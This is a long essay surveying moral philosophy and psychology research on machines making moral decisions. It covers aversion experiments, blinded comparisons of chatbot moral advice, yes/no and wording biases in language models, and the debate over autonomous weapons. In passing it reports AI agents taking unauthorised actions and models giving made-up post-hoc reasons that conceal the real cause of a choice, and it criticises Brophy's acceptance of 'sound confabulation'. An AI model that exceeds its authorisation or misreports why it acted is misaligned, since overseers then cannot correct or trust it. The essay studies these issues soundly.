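In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams defended favouring human beings without appealing to consciousness. He thought that people could care more about human beings simply because they are human, and that this was not a prejudice in the way that racism is. In his view, racists seldom give someone's race as their whole reason, and instead add false claims about intelligence or character. But "it's a human being" can be a reason by itself, for example when someone explains why she went back into a burning house. Williams did not believe that the universe had a point of view, so he did not think she had to claim that human beings matter more from it.

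Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who come to manage the earth and conclude that it would be better to remove humans. He thought that a person who considered the aliens' case on its merits and then sided with them would have misunderstood her own position, and that the right question to ask her would be which side she was on.

Peter Singer, whose attack on speciesism Williams had in mind, replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason. Jeff McMahan doubts that belonging to the same species justifies partiality in the way that being someone's parent does. He thinks it is closer to belonging to the same race, since both are only biological facts. Williams's description of racists is also doubtful, because plenty of people have openly treated race as a sufficient reason. But the burning house example is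 harder for his critics to answer, since hardly anyone thinks the woman should have mentioned the victim's capacities.

Even if Williams is right, he mainly defends giving extra weight to human interests, and his aliens are alarming because they would sacrifice those interests. Partiality to human beings is a weak reason to refuse a machine that serves them as well as any person could, and it may even be a reason to choose the machine. For example, a father who puts his daughter before every principle about who should decide will want the surgeon most likely to save her, whether human or machine.

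A person might still want human beings to run their own affairs, even if something else would run them better. The woman in Moor's example felt this way about letting a robot choose her next meal. This preference is not speciesist, because most people would also not want a foreign government to run their affairs, even a wise and benevolent one.

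## Experiments on how people judge moral decisions made by machines

Many people would rather have a human make a moral decision, whether or not they could defend that preference. Psychologists can measure how strong the preference is and what changes it. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign people to read and judge one of two versions of a story, which are identical except that a doctor makes the decision in one and a computer makes it in the other. If the two groups' average judgments differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to whether the doctor or the computer decided.

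The experiment cannot show that people are wrong to judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same action. People who read that a man collected a six-year-old girl from school will rightly judge him differently if he is a stranger than if he is her father, although he does the same thing in both cases. Judging the machine more harshly is a bias only if the difference people are reacting to does not matter morally, and average ratings cannot show whether it does.

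### Bigman and Gray's nine studies

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of volunteers from the United States and Canada, recruited through a website that pays people for small online tasks. In most of the studies, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the decider was appropriate, that it should make the decision, and that it should be forbidden from making it. The researchers reversed the third rating and averaged all three to measure how permissible participants found it for that decider to make the decision.

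| Decision | Outcome in the story | People recruited | Human decider | Machine decider | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | None given | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
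| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of people's ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, so most of these gaps are very large.

In the missile strike story and the version of the surgery story where the child dies, participants read that the computer totally lacked emotional compassion, while the colonel or doctor had a great capacity for it. Because these descriptions made the machine look bad, Bigman and Gray repeated the missile study without them. The gap shrank only slightly, to 2.77 against 1.65.

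The aversion persisted when the outcome was good. In a further missile study with 485 people, half read that the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. They thought better of both the colonel and the computer, but the gap between the two did not change significantly. The surgery scenario gave the same result when the child lived and regained control of his body. So even if people assumed that a machine would get worse results, that would not fully explain their aversion.

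### What people think the machine lacks

Participants also rated how much each decision-maker could think (plan and communicate, for example) and how much it could feel (pain, fear or happiness). They judged the machines able to think a little and feel almost nothing. The parole computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the human committee.

Bigman and Gray then tested whether these ratings could explain the aversion. After they accounted for the ratings, the difference between human and machine was no longer significant in the surgery studies, the original missile study and its repeat. A smaller difference remained in the parole study and in the missile study that varied the outcome. Perceived thinking helped explain the aversion in every study, and perceived feeling did in all but the surgery study in which the child recovers.

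This suggests that ordinary people hold something like Véliz's view that a moral decider must be able to feel. But the researchers measured these opinions about minds without manipulating them, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding on parole may rate it lower on everything. A better test is to change how much feeling people see in the machine and check whether their verdicts change too. Bigman and Gray tried this with a medical computer that either spoke in a flat voice or spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions. The expressive version raised its feeling score from 1.14 to 1.95, but the permissibility scores, 2.29 and 2.43, did not differ significantly. They suspect that an emotional machine also unsettles people, which might cancel out the benefit. In the same kind of test with a human, however, people thought it more permissible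 for a colonel to order a strike when the story gave him more capacity for feeling.

### What reduced the aversion

People were more willing to involve a computer when a human made the final decision. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer.

Better performance helped too, but only when people could see both deciders side by side. When doctor and computer each succeeded in 75 per cent of cases, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded in 95 per cent of cases and the doctor still in 75, 72 per cent chose it. In another version each person rated only one decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. There the higher success rate made no significant difference. A computer that was right 95 per cent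 of the time scored 2.63, and an average doctor scored 2.94. (The paper prints an effect size of 0.34 for the overall gap between doctor and computer in this version. That does not fit the paper's own test statistic and is probably a slip for 0.034.)

The 7 per cent figure shows which option people preferred, but not how strongly. If two surgeons are equally good, a patient with even a slight preference for one will choose that one every time. The 72 per cent figure is better evidence of how strong the preference was. For most people in that group, twenty extra successes in every hundred cases outweighed any objection they had to the computer, but for the other 28 per cent they did not.

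These results are from 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, and the participants were judging strangers' emergencies. Bigman and Gray also did not test whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions, so people might have been just as unhappy about a computer making decisions with no moral stakes.

### Blame for robots and for people

Who may decide is a different question from who deserves blame afterwards. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues have studied blame since the mid-2010s. In one of their dilemmas, four people will die unless the decider sacrifices a fifth. Malle and Scheutz's paper *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) reports that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. When the robot looked more human, people's judgments of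 it were closer to their judgments of a human.

Later work, summarised in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), found that people held humans and machines to the same norms when asked what the agent *should* do. Other experiments suggest that people judge robots by more than the number of lives they save. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a Finnish-led study with 3,752 participants, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. The pattern appeared again in a web survey of about 19,000 people.

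Malle and his colleagues also used a military case in *AI in the Sky* (2019), in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system must either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, which may kill a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Many participants were not comfortable judging the machines morally, including 28 per cent for the AI system and 49 per cent for the drone. Those who did judge applied the same standard to all three, and more than 80 per cent said that the agent should launch.

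People still blamed humans and machines differently, depending on what the agent chose. Malle and his colleagues attribute this to the justifications people could imagine. People can excuse a pilot who launches a strike partly because his superiors in the chain of command approved it. They less readily think of a machine as having superiors in that sense, so the same approval excuses it less.

The comparisons of blame leave out people who refused to judge, who were nearly half of those asked about the drone. The finding that people blame drones differently from pilots therefore applies only to those who think a drone can be morally judged. Oddly, many more people were willing to judge "an AI" than a drone that faced the same choice. The term "AI" may suggest more of a mind. If so, people's willingness to judge depends on how the machine is described as well as on what it does.

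### Judging the words without knowing who wrote them

In all of these studies people knew that a machine was deciding, so their verdicts mixed an opinion of the decision with a reaction to the label "machine". Researchers can separate the two by *blinding*, or hiding the source. If people compare two pieces of advice without knowing that a machine wrote one of them, only the text can affect their preference. If a second group compares the same advice with labels, the difference between the two groups' preferences is the effect of the labels.

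In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, philosophy undergraduates had written one passage and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the other. Participants did not know that a machine had written any of the passages. They rated the writer of the GPT-4 passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, but not more compassionate, and agreed with those passages more often.

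The preference was consistent but not overwhelming. On average, people agreed with the model in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. The students' answers were also a fairly weak comparison, because the students were taking an introductory course and were asked for a few sentences, although the researchers picked the best answers from 68 students.

Blinding fails if participants can tell which passages a machine wrote, because those who dislike chatbots will mark these passages down even without a label. Aharoni and colleagues checked for this by asking participants, before mentioning computers, who they thought had written the passages. Only seven suspected a machine. Once participants knew that a machine had written one passage in each pair, however, 80 per cent of them identified it more than half the time, citing word choice and length as clues. The blinding probably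 held because it had not occurred to participants to look for machine writing. It might not hold today, now that far more people read chatbot prose every week.

Even when raters can't tell who wrote an answer, its style can still influence them. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style explains why people rated the model's moral reasoning so highly. This is plausible for ratings of intelligence, since fluent writers often seem cleverer than they are. How well the models reason about morality is a separate question that requires testing the models themselves.

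Danica Dillion, Gray and others compared a newer model with an expert in a paper published in 2025. The main results given here come from accounts of the earlier preprint. In the first study, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of other Americans. In the second, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and no less nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with caution, given how hard the column's questions are. Some of the columns, including Appiah's answers, may also have been in the model's training data.

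### How much the label matters

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that its style would not give it away. They then divided 642 people into three groups:

- People who saw only the dilemmas said whether they would want advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6 per cent of the time.
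- People who saw both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, preferred the human's 53.2 per cent of the time.
- People who saw the same advice without labels preferred the human's 46.3 per cent of the time.

The label therefore lowered the model's share by about seven percentage points once people could read what it had written. Reading good advice may explain only part of the much larger drop, from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent, because the two groups answered different questions. The first group said whose advice they would want for themselves, and the second said which advice was more useful to the reader who had asked. A person can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a human being.

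People's beliefs about who wrote a moral justification can affect whether they agree with it, even when those beliefs are wrong. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 153 people justifications for choices in moral and everyday dilemmas, half from humans and half from models in the GPT-3.5 family. Participants guessed the source correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one. In the most upsetting dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models than with people. But across all the dilemmas, they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written.

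Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but disagreeing with an answer might instead lead people to believe that a machine wrote it. A reader who finds an answer repugnant may decide that no human could have written it. In the bridge cases, people liked the models' answers and tended to credit them to humans, as one would expect if they assume that acceptable answers come from people. Both explanations involve an unflattering assumption about machines, but the assumption changes people's moral judgments only if the anti-AI bias explanation is right.

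None of these blinded studies tests whether people would let a machine decide. A person who receives advice can still reject it, and 64 of Bigman and Gray's 100 participants preferred roughly that arrangement. Although Aharoni and colleagues' participants had just favoured GPT-4's passages, they averaged 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked how willing they were to seek moral advice from a chatbot.

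### Soldiers and dying patients

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) was a field study in which American military cadets received advice on an ethical problem from either a robot or a human. The cadets weighed the same considerations in both cases, mainly the number of deaths against principles about killing, but those advised by the robot often questioned its standing to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some distrusted the robot's moral reasoning even when they agreed with its suggestion, and none described following it blindly. Because cadets may one day command such machines, their doubts are more telling than those of online volunteers. There seems to be no comparable recent study of soldiers outside the United States, whose attitudes could well be different.

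Eight experiments on end-of-life care with 5,837 participants, published in 2025, found that people approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. Keeping a human in charge had partly removed the aversion to machine decisions in Bigman and Gray's studies, but here it made no difference whether the AI decided or only recommended. When the doctors kept life support on, people judged the AI and the human alike, which is hard to explain by a general dislike of machines in medicine. The aversion came partly from a belief that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself, which are ordinary reasons to distrust any doctor.

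### Prejudice or a concern about who answers

If people remain averse to machines making moral decisions even when they accept that the machine performs as well as a human, one explanation is prejudice. They may mark the machine down for being a machine, as an employer might mark down an applicant for her accent. The other explanation is concern about accountability. When a doctor makes a fatal mistake, the family can demand an explanation, a court can examine what she did, and she can lose her licence. People may suspect that when a computer makes the same mistake, everyone involved will blame the computer.

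*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) gives the suspicion some support. In its experiment with about 100 people, participants led to see more of a mind in an AI held it more responsible for a harm and the company less responsible. The effects were small and statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. If they are real, a company could escape some blame by making its product seem more human.

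Existing studies cannot establish whether people's aversion to machines making moral decisions comes from prejudice or from concern about who will answer for the result. People are less averse when a doctor decides on a computer's advice, but that arrangement changes both who decides and who is accountable. The aversion persists even when the child recovers and nobody has to answer for the outcome. This need not indicate prejudice, because participants were rating whether the machine should have been the one to decide, and a hospital has to settle that before anyone knows how the operation will go.

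A better experiment would vary accountability separately. All participants would read that the decider, a doctor or a computer, succeeds in 95 per cent of cases, and the researchers would check that the participants believed it. A third would read nothing about who answers for mistakes. Another third would read that the hospital's medical director must explain every decision to the family and can lose her job over a careless one, although she does not approve the decisions in advance. The last third would read that nobody can be held accountable, because the law gives both the doctor and the hospital immunity.

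If people are worried about accountability, the gap between doctor and computer should be widest when the story doesn't say who is accountable, since they will assume that a doctor answers for her mistakes and a computer does not. The gap should shrink when the director is accountable for both the doctor and the computer, and also when nobody is accountable for either. If people are prejudiced, the gap should be about the same in all three versions. But a steady gap would not prove prejudice, because some participants might think, as Véliz does, that a moral decider must be able to feel.

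## Tests of moral reasoning in current AI systems

People often rate a language model's moral advice above a person's when they don't know who wrote it. These ratings show that models can produce answers people approve of, but not why the models produce them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

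A model can imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. When a woman asks a chatbot whether she may lie to her husband about where she was, it may advise against it because the lie would damage his trust, or only because people who write about lying to a husband usually disapprove. The advice is the same in both cases. The problem is worst with famous dilemmas, because models' training data includes experts' answers to them.

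Most existing tests reveal little about whether a model can reason morally. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise researchers for mainly checking whether a model's verdicts match people's. We would not call a program good at maths for perfectly predicting how people answer maths questions, because it would also reproduce their mistakes.

### Changing the facts and changing the words

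The two explanations of the chatbot's advice lead to different predictions when the facts change. If the woman was out arranging her husband's surprise party, a chatbot that responds to reasons should say the lie is fine. If she was out on Tuesday instead of Monday, its advice should stay the same. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, uses both changes to explain what Haas and colleagues want to test.

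In a hypothetical test, a model gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases and gets 90 right. A tester then rewords every question without changing the facts or the right answer, and the model reverses 30 of its verdicts. Only 10 of the original verdicts were wrong, so at least 20 of the reversals turn a right verdict into a wrong one. The model is therefore right under both wordings in only 60 to 70 cases.

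Some of those reversals could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. The tester should therefore also repeat the original questions unchanged. If the model reverses 10 verdicts when the questions are repeated, the new wording explains only about 20 of the 30 reversals.

Stability alone is weak evidence of moral reasoning, because a model that outputs "no" for every case never reverses a verdict. The tester also has to change, in each case, a fact that matters, so that the right verdict reverses. The numbers in this table are invented too.

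| Respondent | Verdicts that stay when only the wording changes | Verdicts that reverse when a relevant fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Tosses a coin | About 50 | About 50 |
| The model in the example | 70 | 80 |
| Responds perfectly to reasons | 100 | 100 |

Testers have to use some of their own moral views to decide which facts are relevant. If a system gives one verdict when a man pushes a stranger off a bridge and another when he diverts a trolley towards him, testers who think the difference matters will count the change as a success, and those who don't will count it as a failure. Tests are least open to dispute when they change only details that no moral view could treat as relevant, such as the labels on the options.

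A change of language or role is harder to classify. A model that is stricter about duties to parents in Korean than in English may be responding to a real difference in custom. To rule that out, a tester could describe the same family in the same town in both languages. A model playing a doctor may rightly refuse to reveal a secret that it would reveal when playing a friend, but its verdict on whether a third person acted wrongly should be the same in both roles.

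### The preference for "no" and for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that models fail such tests. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

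*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that AI models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas much more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The models also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their recommendation. People's answers changed only a little with the wording. Both biases reappeared in a second study, with rewritten dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third that used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

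The preference for inaction is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than the preference for "no". Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and there is some reason for caution when a chatbot has only one side of a story. But if a model answers "no" to both "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep quiet?", at least one answer is wrong on any moral view.

In a fourth study, Cheung and her colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot caused the biases. That is plausible, though the comparison covers only one family of models. People who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually compare answers to the same question,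 but this kind of contradiction appears only between answers to differently worded questions.

The preference for "no" also appears on non-moral questions and in languages other than English. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards "no" whether that answer meant agreement or disagreement. These were also older models.

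### What happened when Huang tested newer models

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials with different amounts of reasoning. A "yes" answer combines a verdict, a word and the position of an option on the page. Huang varied these separately to find which influenced the answer.

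The biggest effect was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off. In each dilemma, one option broke a moral rule or sacrificed someone for the greater good. The model was 91 percentage points less likely to back that option when backing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Almost all of this came from a pull towards the word "no" and towards whichever answer came last on the page. (Huang had fewer usable answers than planned for this model, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

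GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when Huang only swapped "Do you approve?" for "Do you oppose?". But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, a bias that measured 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. A tester who relied on the simple swap would have ranked it among the best models. Claude Opus 5 was nearly unbiased at maximum reasoning, but not with reasoning off. Every model showed at least one bias in every setting.

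These biases mattered most in close cases. Huang also asked the models to rate each option numerically, and the wording effects largely disappeared in dilemmas where a model's ratings clearly favoured one side. Some of the remaining inconsistency may be less serious than it looks, because Huang treats approving and opposing as opposites, while someone who is torn can honestly say that she does neither.

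When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, they chose one option in 97.5 per cent of answers. Other models classified the answers, and those from two different model families agreed 99.3 per cent of the time. The decisions also fitted the numerical ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So the models had fairly stable leanings that the yes-or-no format distorted. Cheung and her colleagues' findings are therefore weaker evidence against the idea that models have moral views, but they are just as worrying for anyone who uses a model to approve or reject things, because such systems often use the yes-or-no format.

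Huang classified options by whether they followed a moral rule or served the greater good, not by whether they involved acting, so the results do not show whether newer models still prefer inaction.

### Picking out what matters

A verdict can be consistent and still rest on the wrong features of a case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore tested moral reasoning in stages. They asked six models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of twelve published stories, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Then 590 raters compared the answers in pairs.

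The researchers compared the models with the best human answer for each story, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its biggest advantage was in identifying relevant features, where the result implies that raters would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. This lead is modest, and the models might have seen the stories in training.

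Published stories also make the morally relevant features easier to find, because they leave out most of what doesn't matter. Someone who finds an injured person in the street has to notice the injury among many other things, such as the weather and the person's clothes. When the researchers wrote new stories that mixed the relevant features with many irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

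*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Eight newer models listed the relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as an emotional anecdote or an unrelated chat. A program then scored how similar pairs of lists were in meaning. Lists from the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

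The two results would be compatible even if the 2026 experiment had not used newer models. The 2025 experiment compared the models' lists with people's, while the 2026 experiment compared each model's lists with one another. A model that always overlooked the same victim would do badly in the first and well in the second. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time, just as a respondent who always says no would be perfectly consistent.

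Tests can also underestimate models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that open-ended questions don't draw out everything a model can say about a case. When the researchers instead asked leading models to write marking guides for moral analyses, the guides covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in guides written by people. The models evidently know most of the relevant considerations, but the ones they missed could be minor or decisive.

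### Whether the stated reasons produce the answer

A model can list the right considerations without basing its decision on them. Brophy (2025) warns in *Black Box Deployed* that models often construct their explanations after the decision, citing work by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one experiment, Turpin's team showed models sample questions whose right answer was always option (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on the next question and gave reasons for it without mentioning the pattern.

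The wording effects support the same suspicion. If a model gives moral reasons for opposite choices when only the wording of a case changes, those reasons can't fully explain its choices.

Written reasoning still makes some difference. In Huang's tests, reasoning before answering removed about three quarters of the effect of wording on Sonnet 4.5's answers. (At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1 per cent of trials, despite being asked for it.) But reasoning can improve an answer even if the stated reasons do not determine it, much as counting to ten can make an angry person's reply more sensible.

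A more direct test is to change the fact given as the reason. Suppose a model advises a woman not to lend her car to Tom, who has been drinking and has no licence, and the reason it gives is the drinking. The tester changes the case so that Tom is sober. If the answer is still no, but the reason is now the missing licence, the drinking may never have mattered, or either fact may have been enough by itself. So the tester also gives Tom a licence. If the answer changes to yes, it probably depended on at least one of the two facts, but if the model gives a third objection, the answer was probably going to be no anyway.

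### Brophy's criteria for machines that simulate moral agency

Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks whether they behave enough like moral agents to be used in morally important jobs. He does not think anyone needs to establish that a model understands morality before using it. He proposes ten criteria and illustrates them with a driverless public bus. The bus examples in the table are invented.

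| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | The bus brakes for a pedestrian even if this makes it late |
| Context sensitivity | It waits longer for a passenger with a walking stick |
| Normative integrity | It treats rich and poor districts by the same principles |
| Metaethical awareness | It recognises that reasonable people disagree about some choices |
| System resilience | A passenger cannot trick it into skipping a stop |
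| Trustworthiness | Passengers have good grounds for relying on it |
| Corrigibility | It changes its behaviour when the operator corrects it |
| Partial transparency | It can give a reason for an emergency stop |
| Functional autonomy | It handles ordinary problems without calling the depot |
| Moral imagination | It finds a third option when the two obvious ones are bad |

For deciding whether to run the bus, the criteria are more useful than asking whether it is a moral agent. They overlap, since trustworthiness largely sums up several of the others, and Brophy admits that many are hard to measure precisely.

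He also gives less weight to strict consistency, because varied verdicts can reflect sensitivity to context. That is a defence of the bus that waits longer for some passengers than for others, but not of the models Oh and Demberg (2025) tested in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, whose answers shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

The most doubtful part of the proposal is what Brophy calls "sound confabulation". He would accept reasons that a model makes up after the event, as long as they are intelligible and morally respectable. Suppose the bus hits a cyclist, and the explanation it gives is that braking harder would have injured its passengers. That may show that the action was defensible. But if the real cause was that the camera missed the cyclist, engineers who believe the explanation won't fix the camera, and the same fault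 could cause another accident.

### Which conditions for agency the tests reach

Tests like these bear on three of the capacities that philosophers require of a moral agent. A tester can check for moral concepts by asking the model whether hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, a question that four-year-olds answer well. She can check responsiveness to reasons by changing the facts of a case, and understanding by asking the model to explain a wrong in a new case, as in Hills's examples of the dentist and the vet. Functionalists can take consistently good results as showing that the model has these capacities, but defenders of the standard view will say that recognising a reason *as* a reason requires more than good test results can show.

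*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models lack moral competence if the term implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. This may be right, but the tests described here cannot show it, because they measure how models assess cases, not whether the models care about anyone. They also cannot detect experience, since a model that feels nothing could give the same answers.

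Ownership of action is less clear-cut. Keshet thinks that a language model has no single standpoint from which it could endorse or disown its outputs, and cites Cheung and her colleagues' results as part of a broader case against agency in such models. The results give some support, because a model whose choice depends on how a question is phrased shows little commitment to any answer. But by the same reasoning, Huang's free-text results should count slightly in favor of ownership, since the decisions that models stated in their own words were consistent with the numerical ratings they gave separately. Neither result shows whether a model regards a decision as its own, and asking the model would not settle the question, because developers could train it to say "I stand by that" whenever anyone asks.

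All of these tests also concern what models say about written cases. Kilov and colleagues caution in their 2026 paper that analysing a case well does not guarantee acting well. This caution has become more pressing because AI agents have taken unauthorised actions this year.

### Whether people would pass

People would be less swayed by the wording of yes-or-no questions than the models Cheung and her colleagues tested, but they would not pass every test. People also prefer inaction, though less strongly. As Garcia and colleagues note, people are also less willing to push a man in front of a trolley than to divert the trolley towards him, though they may be responding to a real moral difference. The order in which cases are presented is harder to defend as a moral consideration, yet Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that it influenced even professional philosophers' verdicts.

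People's stated reasons are not always their actual reasons either. In 2012 Lars Hall and his colleagues asked people to rate moral statements on a form, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of some of the statements. Many participants did not notice and argued for the opposite of the view they had just expressed.

Requiring perfect consistency would leave few moral agents. A fairer test would be how someone responds when a friend points out an inconsistency. A reasonable adult usually changes one of her verdicts or explains why the cases differ. A tester could point out a model's inconsistencies in the same way, and also accuse it of some that it had not committed. The false accusations would help distinguish a model that corrects only its real mistakes, as people do at their best, from one that defers to the tester and apologises every time.

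When deciding whether to delegate a decision, however, it may be right to hold a machine to a stricter standard than people meet. Suppose a hospital network has 200 doctors who decide on requests for an expensive treatment. In close cases, some lean towards yes and others towards no, and colleagues can overrule the worst decisions. If the network replaces them all with one model that leans towards no, close cases will all tend to be refused. The network could reduce this risk by having the model write a recommendation instead of answering yes or no, and by sending a doctor any case in which rewording the question changes the model's answer.

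## Moral arguments for and against letting machines decide to kill

Someone killed by an air strike cannot appeal the decision, unlike a patient who is refused treatment by a hospital's program. The law of war requires whoever chooses a target to tell combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect, and spare anyone who has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. Soldiers often break these rules, and the main moral argument for letting machines choose targets is that machines might break them less often.

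### Arkin's case for delegation

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gives six reasons to expect that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers in war. First, a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who isn't sure whether a man is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait. It would also feel no fear or anger, have better sensors, and combine information faster than a person can. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin cites such thinking as a likely factor when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

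Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes partly from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, meaning they had needlessly damaged property, or hit or kicked someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the troops thought they should treat all civilians as insurgents. The survey suggests that human standards are low, but it didn't measure how often troops killed unlawfully, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on.

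Emotions can also stop soldiers from killing. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of 400 men fired at enemy positions, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have disputed those figures. But if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, a machine without emotions would lack their reluctance as well as their anger.

Arkin is convinced that machines can behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, but he says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed. He lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. In his half of a printed debate, *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, he writes that he is not in favour of such weapons and hopes nobody ever needs to use them.

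The claim also doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent. Arkin (2017), in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, notes that philosophers associate autonomy with moral agency and free will, and he says elsewhere that he doesn't use the word that way. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons can't be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Arkin could accept this and still say that armies should use these weapons if they kill fewer civilians.

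In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that engineers can meet Arkin's condition in most wars. A machine that targets armed men would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and fighters from the many people who carry guns for other reasons. A badly wounded soldier lying alone can look much like one lying in ambush. But Sparrow thinks the task is far easier where there are few civilians, as in submarine warfare or air-to-air combat, and accepts that machines might be more reliable than people there.

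Some writers suggest a machine could ask a human operator about hard cases. Sparrow replies that if people can't trust a machine's moral judgement, they can't trust it to notice when its judgement is unreliable. That seems too strong, since a machine's answer can be shown to be unreliable if it changes when the question is reworded, even if nobody knows the right answer. But this check would miss a machine that consistently mistook umbrellas for rifles. Asking for help also takes time and a radio link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for situations where they may have neither.

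### Moral judgement and the right reasons

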